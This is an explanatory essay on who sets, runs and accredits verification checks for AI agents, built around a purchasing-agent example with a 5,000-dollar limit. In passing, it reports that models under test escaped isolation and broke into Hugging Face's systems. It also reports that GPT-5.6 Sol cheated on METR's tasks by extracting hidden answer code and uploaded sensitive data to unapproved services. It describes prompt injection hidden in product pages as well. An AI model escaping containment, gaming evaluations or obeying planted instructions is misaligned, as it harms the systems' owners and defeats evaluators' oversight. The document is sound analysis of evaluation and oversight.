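# Who decides how AI agents are verified: standards, accreditation and independent checking

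## What is being checked, and who does which job

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that acts through software tools or accounts with little step-by-step human direction. Agents can already work alone for hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop for goods, according to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). People usually want some assurance about an agent before giving it access to their money or records. A laboratory can test the agent, an auditor can review its logs, and some processors can produce signed evidence of the software they run. Each of these checks is a verification protocol, a specified procedure that takes evidence about an agent and returns pass, fail or undetermined on a stated claim.

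Someone has to decide which protocols are accepted, for which claims, and who may use them. Regulators, standards organisations, trade associations and large buyers all make such decisions, and "governance body" is the general name for any of them. These arrangements are decades old for electrical goods, but they barely existed for AI agents when two events in 2026 made them urgent.

OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in July, models it was testing got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI itself then chose two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack and limited their analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*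 (2026).

In September the governor of California signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The state has begun to decide who may check AI systems, though little has been settled anywhere about how to check them. SB 813 does not require any developer to obtain an assessment (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

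### A purchasing agent with a 5,000-dollar limit

Suppose a company uses an agent to buy its supplies. The agent reads requests from staff, compares sellers, places orders and pays from a company account. It may spend up to 5,000 dollars per order without approval, but must wait for a manager to confirm anything larger.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent of this type as a model plus two layers of software. The model does the planning. The "harness" turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it, in a loop of planning, acting and observing. The "scaffold" gives the model access to tools, which for a purchasing agent would include sellers' websites and the payment account. The harness can also contain approval checkpoints. The 5,000-dollar limit is therefore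 probably set in the harness or the bank account, so a laboratory that tests only the model will learn very little about whether the limit holds.

The wording of the claim matters too. "The agent never pays more than 5,000 dollars on one order without approval" is true of an agent that splits an 8,000-dollar purchase into two orders of 4,000, and of one that signs up for a service at 900 dollars a month and never cancels. If the company cares about total spending, it needs a different claim, and probably a different check.

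A seller that receives an order, or a bank that sees a payment, will want to know whose agent is acting before asking about the agent's limit. Often nobody outside the company can tell. According to a NIST concept paper cited in *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), organisations commonly run agents as generic service accounts, which are logins for software with no dedicated identity or accountability controls. The bank can see that the company's software paid, but not which agent did it or on whose instruction. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agents asks for a verifiable digital identity for each agent and a record of who authorised what. Existing technical standards don't fit agents well. *AI Identity* (2026) reviews several and rates SAML, a common standard for signing in to company software, as a failure for agents because it assumes a human at a browser. It gives OAuth 2.0, which lets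 one service use an account on another within set permissions, a "partial", in part because OAuth cannot follow a permission through several hand-offs.

The next thing to check is what the agent may do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) uses the term "automation boundary" for the line between actions that require a human and actions the agent can take alone, and connects it to the risk management that Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires of providers. The 5,000-dollar limit is such a boundary. Some technology exists for proving that a user granted the permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists AP2, a payment protocol then at version 0.2, which supports verifiable user authorisation for purchases by agents. This proof doesn't show whether the agent kept to the permission.

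A third kind of claim is about how the agent behaves under attack. A dishonest seller could hide instructions in a product page for the agent to accept a higher price or ship the goods elsewhere. The buyer and the bank both want to know how often the agent would obey. Testers measure that rate on a particular collection of attacks, and it may be quite different for an attack that nobody thought to include.

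Finally, someone has to check which model version and tools are actually running, because the company may have tested one version in spring and be using another by summer. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a certificate containing a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the agent's complete tool configuration, so that anyone can notice when a tool has changed. Its proposals for checking the model itself include a replay, in which a verifier runs the recorded inputs again and flags the agent if the outputs diverge by more than a declared threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the usual protocols for connecting agents to tools (MCP) and to each other (A2A) don't let an agent prove that its declared capabilities match its actual ones, and concludes that high-stakes delegation needs independent verification.

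In practice, some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, an agent could carry valid proof of its owner, permissions and version, and still send 4,900 dollars to a fraudster.

### Five jobs behind the word "approved"

When people call a product "approved", they treat at least five separate jobs as one: writing the standard, running the check, certifying, accrediting the checker, and enforcing. The usual terms for distinguishing them come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard that two international organisations, ISO and IEC, publish jointly as ISO/IEC 17000. It uses "conformity assessment" to mean showing that something meets stated requirements. That can be a product, a process, a person or an organisation. It can also be a claim, which is useful for AI agents.

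A home Wi-Fi router on sale in the United States goes through the whole chain.

**Writing the standard.** First, someone writes down what the router has to do. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) defines a standard as a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules or characteristics for repeated use. It takes this definition from an older ISO/IEC guide. In AI, the word also covers documents that a single company or institute issues on its own. A regulator can also write the requirements. For example, the binding limits on the router's radio emissions are in the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of radio and telecoms.

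Carnahan and Phelps also distinguish performance standards from design standards, using the example of a water pipe. A performance standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and includes a test for it. A design standard specifies the gauge of copper and the diameter, regardless of how the pipe then performs. For the purchasing agent, "no payment above 5,000 dollars without approval" is a performance requirement, and "the harness contains an approval step" is a design requirement. An agent whose harness contains that step could still find a way to make payments without going through it.

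**Running the check.** A laboratory measures what the router emits and writes a test report. Testing produces information, but Carnahan and Phelps stress that it does not include an attestation, the formal statement that the product meets the requirements. Inspections and audits also produce evidence that someone else uses to make a decision.

**Certifying.** A certification body reviews the evidence, decides, and issues the certificate. Certification is attestation by a third party, which is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user. A manufacturer's own attestation is called a declaration. A customer that checks its own supplier is a second party, and the company's bank would arguably be one if it tested the purchasing agent before opening an account for it. The FCC requires devices that transmit radio signals on purpose, such as the router, to be certified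 by a Telecommunication Certification Body, a private firm that the agency has approved.

Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, an outside consultant who works on behalf of the supplier and under its control is still doing first-party work, so an AI developer does not obtain a third-party check merely by hiring someone. The vocabulary also specifies that a statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee by itself. ISO's *Conformity assessment* states that ISO does not provide certification and refers readers to external certification bodies, so a firm that advertises an "ISO certificate" got it from another organization.

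**Accrediting the checker.** An accreditation body examines a laboratory or certifier and formally attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in specific work. In this sense, only checkers can be accredited. A router or an AI purchasing agent cannot be, although a laboratory might be accredited to test one.

Designation is a government's decision that a named organisation may carry out checks that the law recognises, and it is separate from accreditation. The 2004 edition of ISO/IEC 17000, as reproduced by PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, defines designation as "governmental authorization of a conformity assessment body to perform specified assessment activities". For the router, NIST designates already accredited certifiers to the FCC, which then formally recognises them and accepts their results within the scope of that recognition. New Zealand also requires accreditation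 before designation under several of its trade agreements, according to IANZ's *Designated conformity assessment body*. Governments can choose whether to require accreditation first. A state that wants checkers for AI agents before any accreditor knows how to assess those checkers could designate them on other grounds. Under SB 813, a Californian agency will do so on evidence of expertise, independence and documented methods.

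**Enforcing.** After certified devices go on sale, the certifier must sample them from suppliers or the market, retest them, and report to the FCC every year. It can withdraw a certificate, but only a public authority can punish a company or order a recall. Carnahan and Phelps describe a fuller set of tools for children's products, where the US Consumer Product Safety Commission combines independent testing with civil and criminal penalties, import surveillance and a recall system. Without a public authority to enforce it, a certificate for an AI purchasing agent is information that a bank may use or ignore.

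One organisation can do several of these jobs. ISO/IEC uses the term "scheme owner" for the organisation that develops and maintains the whole set of rules, including which products are covered, what requirements they must meet and how they are checked. The scheme owner may be a government, a trade association or even a certifier. A payment network that wrote rules for purchasing agents and chose the laboratories to test those agents would be a scheme owner, even if it didn't consider itself a standards body.

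### Six decisions for a governance body

A scheme owner or regulator that wanted to approve purchasing agents would have six things to decide.

| Decision | For the purchasing agent | Where the argument continues |
|---|---|---|
| Which claims need checking | The spending limit alone, or also identity, version and resistance to attack | What each kind of test or proof can show about an agent |
| Which protocols count for each claim | Payment logs, staged attacks, signed permissions, replay | When a verification protocol counts as acceptable |
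| What result passes | How many forbidden payments, in how many trials | Who writes the standards for AI agents; How the standard setters are held to account |
| Who may run the protocol | The company, its bank, or a designated outsider | Who may carry out the checks; How the checkers are checked; Independence from the company being checked |
| Where the result is recognised | Whether a bank in Singapore accepts a Californian finding | What an approval covers and when it ends |
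| When it lapses | Whether a new model or a new tool voids the approval | What an approval covers and when it ends |

A scheme can fail before any testing starts if it leaves out claims that matter. Carnahan and Phelps imagine an electrical safety standard for coffee pots that covers the cord but not the heating element. Every pot could pass an honest test, and buyers still wouldn't know whether their pots were safe. A scheme that checked only the purchasing agent's spending limit would be incomplete in much the same way. But evaluations take time and money, so checking everything isn't a solution either. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria for when an independent check is necessary, such as how severe and reversible the harm could be and how much autonomy the system has. They think the need depends more on the use than on the model, so the same model may warrant an outside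 evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

Deciding which protocols count is hard because claims about the past and claims about the future need different checks. In ISO/IEC's usage, verification confirms the truth of claims about past events, and validation confirms the plausibility of claims about an intended future use. An auditor with complete payment records can verify that the agent made no unapproved payment above 5,000 dollars in March. The claim that it will never make one is about the future, so in these terms the most anyone can do is validate it. Kalkar and colleagues, like most people who write about AI, use "verification" for both.

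The pass mark is a separate decision, and part of it is arithmetic. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 different hidden instructions on the agent and it resists them all. If the trials are independent and typical of real attacks, an agent that gives way 3% of the time would still resist all 100 about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). That would be a false pass if the claim was that the agent gives way less than 1% of the time. More trials would lower the false pass rate, which is how often a protocol passes an agent for which the claim is untrue. How low that rate has to be depends on who bears the loss, which no laboratory can settle by testing.

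Who may run the protocol depends partly on competence and partly on who has a stake in the result. The company knows its own agent best but also has the most to gain from a pass. When a government designates an outsider, it also has to specify what that outsider may check. In Britain, the Secretary of State appoints the checkers for a range of regulated products, and the letter of appointment sets out which products each may assess, according to the government's *Guidelines on the appointment of UK conformity assessment bodies*.

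Whether a certificate is recognized in other countries depends on agreements between countries or between accreditors. For ordinary goods, accreditation bodies evaluate one another and accept the results of each other's accredited checkers, so a certificate issued in one country can be accepted in others. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) identifies IAF and ILAC, the international networks of accreditors, as the infrastructure for this, but says they still have to be extended to AI. Until then, a company that sells a purchasing agent in ten countries may face ten separate checks of the same claim.

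Verification also has to account for how long a result lasts. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a certifier may suspend an approval for a time or withdraw it altogether, and surveillance, the systematic repetition of checks, is supposed to keep it valid in between. A router mostly stays as it was when the laboratory measured it, but an agent may change, so Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a recorded version of the agent, with its components, outside tools, permitted uses and operating environment. A new model version would require another review, and a finding for one workflow or jurisdiction would not automatically apply to another. Under that rule, if the company lent its purchasing agent to a French subsidiary and connected it to a second supplier's catalogue, the original finding would not cover the new arrangement until somebody had reviewed it.

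## What each kind of test or proof can show about an agent

Some protocols for verifying a purchasing agent check signatures, while others test the agent's conduct or examine the model behind it. Each supports some claims about the agent, but none covers everything a bank or a seller might want to know.

Any of these protocols can pass an agent for which the claim is untrue (a false pass) or reject one for which it is true (a false fail). False passes result in bad payments for the bank, and false fails mean the company loses the use of an agent that would have worked.

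### Signed credentials

The holder of a private key can use it to sign a message digitally, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly that message. Signatures are therefore good evidence of who is acting for whom. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a scheme in which an agent presents three signed records, called tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and in the third the user authorises the agent to act within stated limits and until a stated time. The service receiving the tokens checks that they belong together before it grants access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a simpler form, a single access token that names both the user and the agent.

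AP2, Google's payment protocol, takes this further. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works when the user is away. The user first signs an "open mandate", which contains constraints such as a budget and names the agent's public key so that no other agent can use it. The agent then fills a cart, the merchant signs the cart, and the agent signs a "closed mandate" containing a hash of that exact cart. The merchant and the payment firms check the signatures, the hash and the user's constraints before any money moves. These checks could catch an agent that splits a large purchase into smaller orders, as long as the user has set a total budget as well as a limit per order.

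A valid signature covers the cart, but not the web pages, tool results and messages that led the agent to fill it. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted, since someone may have manipulated what the agent read beforehand. They showed this on their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2. AP2's documentation lists the user's true intent among the things that merchants need to be sure of but current payment systems cannot confirm. Signed records are more useful after something has gone wrong. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, for example, produces a proof of what the user authorised, which *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes as helping to resolve disputes rather than prevent them.

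Permission is also harder to prove once the agent passes part of the job to another agent. Each hand-off is supposed to narrow the list of permitted actions. *AI Identity* reports that no widely used token format carries a verifiable record of the whole chain of hand-offs, and that services have no shared vocabulary for deciding whether one permission is narrower than another. Cryptography can stop a later agent from widening a permission, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that in some systems a model chose how broad the original permission would be.

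### Hardware attestation

Some processors can compute a hash of the software they load and sign it with a key built into the chip. A bank could compare this signed hash, called an attestation, with the hash of the version a laboratory tested. If the two match and the chip is sound, the chip is running the tested version. If the company running the agent rents its model from an AI developer over the internet, the attestation has to come from the developer's processors, since the company's computers never load the model.

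Attestation is evidence of which software is running, but not of whether that software is any good. It also covers only the machines that produce it. The company could run an attested agent for the bank to inspect and a second, unattested one with the same login to the payment account. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish checking that declared uses of computing power are what their owner claims from checking that there are no undeclared uses.

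Baker and colleagues examine whether rival governments could check each other's AI projects, which involve thousands of chips. Some of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips. But they warn that, until much more research has been done, a state could probably get around methods that rely on chips or on devices attached to them, and that insecure chips might need replacing. One of their worries is that a supplier could build in a weakness. A bank usually faces a less capable opponent than a government does, so it could reasonably accept attestation that would not satisfy a treaty partner.

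### Re-execution and cryptographic proof

A verifier that doubts a company's account of what its agent did can replay the recorded inputs and compare the outputs. Because the same model can give slightly different outputs on the same input, the verifier has to decide how much difference to allow, which is hard. Honest companies will fail if the threshold is too strict, but a company could swap in a cheaper model and still pass if it is too loose. The verifier also needs a copy of the model, which developers guard closely. Baker and colleagues suggest using small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, and rerunning only part of the work to save money. Nobody yet has a reliable way to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun, which Baker and colleagues list among the open research problems.

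A cryptographic proof lets a checker confirm which model produced an output without rerunning the model. The company publishes a hash-like commitment to its model, then supplies a proof with each output that the committed model produced it. A "zero-knowledge" proof reveals nothing about the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Producing such a proof takes much more computing than running the model.

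Fixed rules are far easier to recheck than a model's output. Every computer will give the same answer on whether a payment of 4,900 dollars falls under a limit of 5,000. *Trust Without Trusting*, a paper from a company that sells a system for checking such rules, describes signed permissions that include a maximum payment, permitted hours, an expiry date and an address where anyone can see whether the permission has been withdrawn. The system compares each proposed action with the permission and signs its verdict, and an outsider with the same data can recompute the verdict.

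Both methods show that a calculation happened as claimed. An agent that obeyed a dishonest seller's hidden instruction will very likely obey it again in the rerun, so the verifier will report a match. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about rules, noting that confirming a model scores below a threshold does not show whether the threshold addresses the danger people were worried about.

### Behavioural testing and red-teaming

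To find out whether an agent obeys hidden instructions, testers have to give it some. A behavioural test puts an agent through a set of situations and uses a scoring rule to count its successes and failures. In red-teaming, testers search for inputs that make the agent misbehave. A single successful attack proves that the agent can fail in that way. Finding no failures is weaker evidence that it won't fail, though testers can calculate how strong that evidence is.

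Suppose a laboratory gives the purchasing agent 3,000 test orders and the agent handles every one correctly. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)^3000. That chance is about 5% when p is 0.1%, and smaller when p is higher, so the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 0.1%.

The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of tests. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients without complications.

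A limit of 0.1% still allows about 20 failures in 20,000 orders. To lower the limit to one failure in 20,000 orders, the laboratory would need 60,000 tests without a failure. If the agent fails one of the original 3,000 tests, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

Requiring a perfect record also fails many agents that meet the claim. Suppose the claim is that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 orders, and it must complete 3,000 tests without a failure to pass. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 will pass about 5% of the time, which seems acceptable, but an agent with a rate of 1 in 5,000, five times better than the claim requires, will be rejected about 45% of the time. If the rule instead allows up to four failures in 10,000 tests, the first agent will pass about 3% of the time and the second will be rejected about 5% of the time. This rule is better for both the bank and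 the company, but it takes 7,000 more tests.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions often fail. The laboratory may have written 30 purchasing situations and reworded each of them 100 times. If the wording doesn't affect whether the agent understands a situation, the laboratory has effectively run about 30 tests, and the limit is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Attackers also violate these assumptions, because a dishonest seller who finds an instruction that works can put it on every product page.

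The number of failures recorded also depends on what the testers notice. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed for how long. A laboratory that looks only at single payments and stops watching after a day will record no failure when the agent signs up for a 900-dollar monthly subscription and never cancels.

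Testers can make tests more realistic by taking them from actual use. OpenAI, for example, gave its model GPT-5.6 Sol tasks that people had previously given to an older model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about 0.25% of coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, the new model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. That figure is useful for coding at OpenAI but would be a poor guide to a purchasing agent, which does different work for people with different habits.

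### How a scoring rule can decide the result

Even after the tests are chosen, testers have to decide what counts as a success. That decision greatly affected the results when METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

METR gives a model software tasks and compares the results with how long those tasks take skilled people. Its main measure, the "50% time horizon", is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. The horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

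GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of these tasks. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids, as when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Depending on what METR did with those attempts, it obtained three very different estimates:

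| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

There is a reasonable argument for each row. A buyer who wants honest work would count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored the rules might count at least some of the cheating as success, because finding a bug in a test environment takes skill. Leaving the attempts out, which sounds neutral, gave METR no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR already had few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

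METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. If a governance body had required a horizon below 24 hours, the model would have passed under the standard method and failed under either of the others. The best verdict would have been "undetermined", which a pass-or-fail protocol does not allow. METR still concluded that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of other leading models, but based this on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

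*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) describes an agent with a success rate of 97% when it must succeed at least once in three attempts, and about 34% when it must succeed in all three. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on each independent attempt would produce these figures (1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97 and 0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The purchasing agent's employer needs every order to be right, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

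### Inspecting the model's internals

A model may behave differently in tests than in use, so some researchers want to examine what happens inside it as well as what it does. For this they need access to its weights, or at least to its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input.

With a "linear probe", researchers train a simple classifier on a model's activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and then use it to classify new examples. With "activation patching", they replace the activations at one point in the model with those from a different input and see how the behaviour changes, which helps to show whether that part of the model causes the behaviour.

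*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, most flags would be false alarms if deception were rare. If 20 of the purchasing agent's 20,000 orders involved deception, the probe would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 200 honest orders, so roughly nine flags in ten would be wrong. A flag would therefore be poor proof of wrongdoing, but the probe would still be a good filter, because a company could check about 220 orders by hand much more easily than 20,000.

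It is also hard to know whether a probe is detecting deception or something that merely tends to accompany it in the training examples. Seth and Sankarapu call this kind of problem the strongest objection to their proposal. They would require evidence from a probe, from activation patching, and from a comparison of the model before and after its safety training, all three together. Someone other than the developer or whoever pays the verifier would have to set the minimum scores, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if it failed to reproduce the developer's results. They think probes and smaller patching experiments are already feasible inside secure hardware for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (also called weights), but full patching is not feasible for models with more than 405 billion.

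Even then, the evidence would support only narrow claims, for example that a model reliably refuses a particular kind of request in a particular context. No current method lets anyone inspect a model and certify that it is safe in general.

### Auditing the company and monitoring the agent

An auditor of company processes examines policies, logs, incident reports and staff rather than the model. A finding that the company has certain procedures and follows them supports a claim such as "a manager reviews every order above 5,000 dollars, and somebody checks the payment log weekly". It doesn't show that the agent sends every such order to the manager.

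Documents can make practices look more orderly than they are, which is a reason to interview people as well. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple, with plenty of precedent, and closer to ready for use than most of the technical methods. However, nobody knows how well they work, because that depends on how many people are involved in a deception and how loyal they are.

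Monitoring uses logs and alerts from real orders and sellers to produce a record of incidents, so it avoids the question of whether a test was realistic. The record can support claims about how the agent has behaved so far, but unless the system can block an action, the bank learns about a bad payment only after making it. In the system that *Trust Without Trusting* describes, for instance, a refusal is a signed record, and the business relying on it decides whether to act.

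A low number of recorded incidents may mean that the agent behaves well or that the monitor misses things. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's internal monitoring had found incidents of misconduct by GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI had disclosed them. A company with worse monitoring would have found fewer incidents. METR adds that outsiders cannot use the usual pre-release tests to establish whether monitoring works, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

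### The audit gap

What a verifier can conclude depends heavily on what it may see. Seth and Sankarapu use five access levels, adapted from earlier work by Stephen Casper and colleagues:

- **Behavioural:** the verifier sends inputs to the model and sees its outputs.
- **Outside-the-box:** it also gets documents, such as descriptions of the model's design and training data.
- **Grey-box:** it sees some internals, such as activations, usually under a confidentiality agreement or in a secure computing environment.
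- **White-box:** it has the full weights, the training data and access to the training process.
- **State-embedded:** a government body checks the system using its legal powers.

An evaluator's access doesn't always fit into one category. For example, OpenAI gave METR the raw written reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, answers to a questionnaire, and a version of the model without some of its usual safeguards, but METR mentions no access to weights or activations in its post.

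Seth and Sankarapu mainly argue that AI laws and guidelines increasingly rely on checks that outsiders cannot carry out. They call this the "audit gap". For each instrument, they estimate the level of access that its accepted evidence requires, and compare it with the highest level that outside evaluators, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They code an instrument green if evaluators already have enough access, amber if they don't but controlled access to the model could close the gap, and red if the check requires access that independent verifiers do not have at any scale.

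The inventory has 21 rows. Seventeen are instruments from 13 jurisdictions, ranging from binding laws to ethical principles. The other four are there for comparison. They include companies' voluntary safety frameworks and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Three rows are red: SB 1047, the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight and conformity assessment, and SB 53, California's 2025 law on transparency by developers of the most advanced models. Sixteen are amber. Singapore's framework, with its AI Verify testing toolkit, is part green and part amber, and a UN resolution has no colour.

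This coding has serious limits. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. They mention four red rows in their discussion, but the inventory has three. To test how much the result depends on their judgement, they recoded five debatable amber rows and found that most instruments still had a gap for at least one type of claim. They did not recode the red rows, which they did not consider matters of judgement.

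Seth and Sankarapu's coding of SB 53 suggests otherwise. They say the law accepts evidence from behavioural tests and documents, and that outside evaluators can often get both. Under their formal definition, that should leave a small gap or none. They code the law red because they read it as presuming that developers can establish much more, including that a model has no hidden objectives. Yet they describe its explicit requirements as a report on how the developer assessed catastrophic risks, and prompt notice of serious incidents. Someone who reads the law as demanding only an honest report would see a much smaller gap. Seth and Sankarapu concede that some of the instruments they coded may deliberately ask for good procedures rather than proof of results, as regulators in other fields often do.

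Their separate table of claims and evidence doesn't depend on how anyone reads a statute, and it is more convincing:

| Claim | Are behavioural tests enough? | Is evidence from internals needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within set bounds | Yes | No |
| The model has a certain capability | Yes | No |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model does not deceive | No | Yes |

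The second row covers showing that a capability exists, which takes only one demonstration. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability is much harder, since a better tester might have brought it out. The "yes" entries in the last column are also less certain than they look, because Seth and Sankarapu don't think inspection of internals is mature enough to settle those claims by itself.

### Where behavioural tests are enough

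Supporters of behavioural testing can accept most of that table. They argue that good tests, combined with a structured argument for why a system is safe, give regulators probabilities they can act on, and that aviation and medical device regulation already works this way. Seth and Sankarapu agree about claims that a tester can break into specific, measurable parts. They consider AI Verify the best example because it mostly covers such claims and third parties can repeat its tests.

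Most of what a bank wants to know about a purchasing agent is of this type: how often it buys the wrong item, favours one supplier over an equally good one, or obeys instructions from a known collection of attacks. A few thousand well-chosen tests can put useful bounds on all of these rates without anyone looking inside the model. If the most the bank can lose is a few thousand dollars, recoverable through a dispute, it has little reason to pay for an investigation of the agent's objectives.

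Seth and Sankarapu object to comparing more dangerous systems with aviation. Engineers know a good deal about how aircraft fail, and physics limits the conditions in which aircraft operate, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the most advanced AI models. The objection is sound for an agent with broad access to the internet and a company's computers, but weaker for an agent in a deliberately restricted environment. If the bank's own software blocks any payment above 5,000 dollars without a manager's approval, the limit holds whatever the model's objectives are.

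The protection then lasts only as long as the restriction does, and somebody has to check the restriction instead of the model. The bank can easily check the spending limit by trying to send 5,001 dollars without approval and seeing whether the payment goes through.

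## When a verification protocol counts as acceptable

A bank can test an agent's 5,000-dollar payment limit itself by trying to send 5,001 dollars, but most people who deal with an agent can't run their own checks. They depend on a governance body to decide which checks count. A verification protocol is acceptable, or admissible, when such a body has agreed to count its result as evidence for a given claim in a given setting. For example, a payment log might be acceptable to a bank that wants to know whether the agent kept to its limit in March, but not to a court that wants to know who approved the orders.

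### Acceptable, valid, sufficient and compulsory

A protocol is valid if it measures what its users claim it measures. It is acceptable if somebody decides to accept it, and that decision can be wrong. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, human overseers should "correctly interpret" a system's output, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that the article sets no test for whether they have. A company could give its overseers saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to have influenced the output most. Seth and Sankarapu think these maps technically satisfy a permissive reading of the article but give no good grounds for believing that anyone has understood the model. If a hidden instruction led the purchasing agent to choose an expensive seller, the map might still highlight the price and the delivery date. A regulator that took the permissive reading would be accepting an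 invalid method. Valid methods also go unaccepted, for example when a laboratory has a good test that no regulator has looked at.

A protocol is sufficient if a pass is enough by itself to establish the claim. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a Vietnamese bank's trial of an agent that screened new customers for money laundering. The agent processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A test that fed the agent correctly converted names would have been a valid check of its ability to match them, and the agent might well have passed. But the test would not have been sufficient, because the bank cared about whether a sanctioned person could open an account, and that also depended on the software that converts the names.

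Whether a company must verify its agents is a separate question from whether regulators accept a particular method. Vietnam's AI law, in effect since March 2026, classes AI in banking and insurance as high-risk, with compliance due in September 2027. Tuan and Sanyal read it as requiring verification before deployment. They also say that business agents don't yet have a standard comparable to those for aircraft or medical device software, so Vietnamese banks may have to verify their agents without an agreed way to do it. Aviation regulators, by contrast, accept a detailed method for ordinary software but don't require companies to use it.

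### Three ways of accepting a method

The simplest approach is a closed list, in which the governance body names every permitted protocol and rejects all others. Certificate issuers work from such a list when they confirm who controls a website. A payment network could publish one for purchasing agents, with a single procedure for checking the spending limit and a single set of staged attacks.

A body can instead write a general rule, such as "the agent must not pay above its limit without approval", and recognise one or more ways to comply with it. A company that follows a recognised method knows the regulator will accept the result, but it may propose a different method. Harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act are meant to work roughly this way.

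The third form is a case-by-case safety argument, often called a safety case. The company argues that its system is safe enough for a particular use and attaches the evidence. Reviewers then accept the argument, reject it or ask for more.

| Form of acceptance | Speed | Predictability | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Quick for each applicant, slow to admit a new method | High | Companies can prepare for a known test, but can't shop around for an easier one |
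| General rule with recognised means of compliance | Quick by the recognised method, slow by any other | High by the recognised method only | A company can follow every step of the method and still miss the purpose of the rule |
| Case-by-case argument | Slow for each applicant, but a new method can be used at once | Low, since reviewers differ | The company selects the evidence and can write the argument around its weak points |

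Suppose researchers invent a much better test for hidden instructions. Under a closed list, companies have to wait for the body to add it. Under a general rule, a company can propose the test and pay to show that it is as good as the recognised one. Under the case-by-case form, a company can use it immediately if the reviewers can judge it. Suppose instead that researchers find the old test is useless. The body with a closed list can remove it for everyone in one decision, but the case-by-case body has to go back through its approvals to find those that relied on it.

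### How aviation accepts software

Aviation regulators use recognised means of compliance for conventional software and, so far, case-by-case arguments for software that learns from data.

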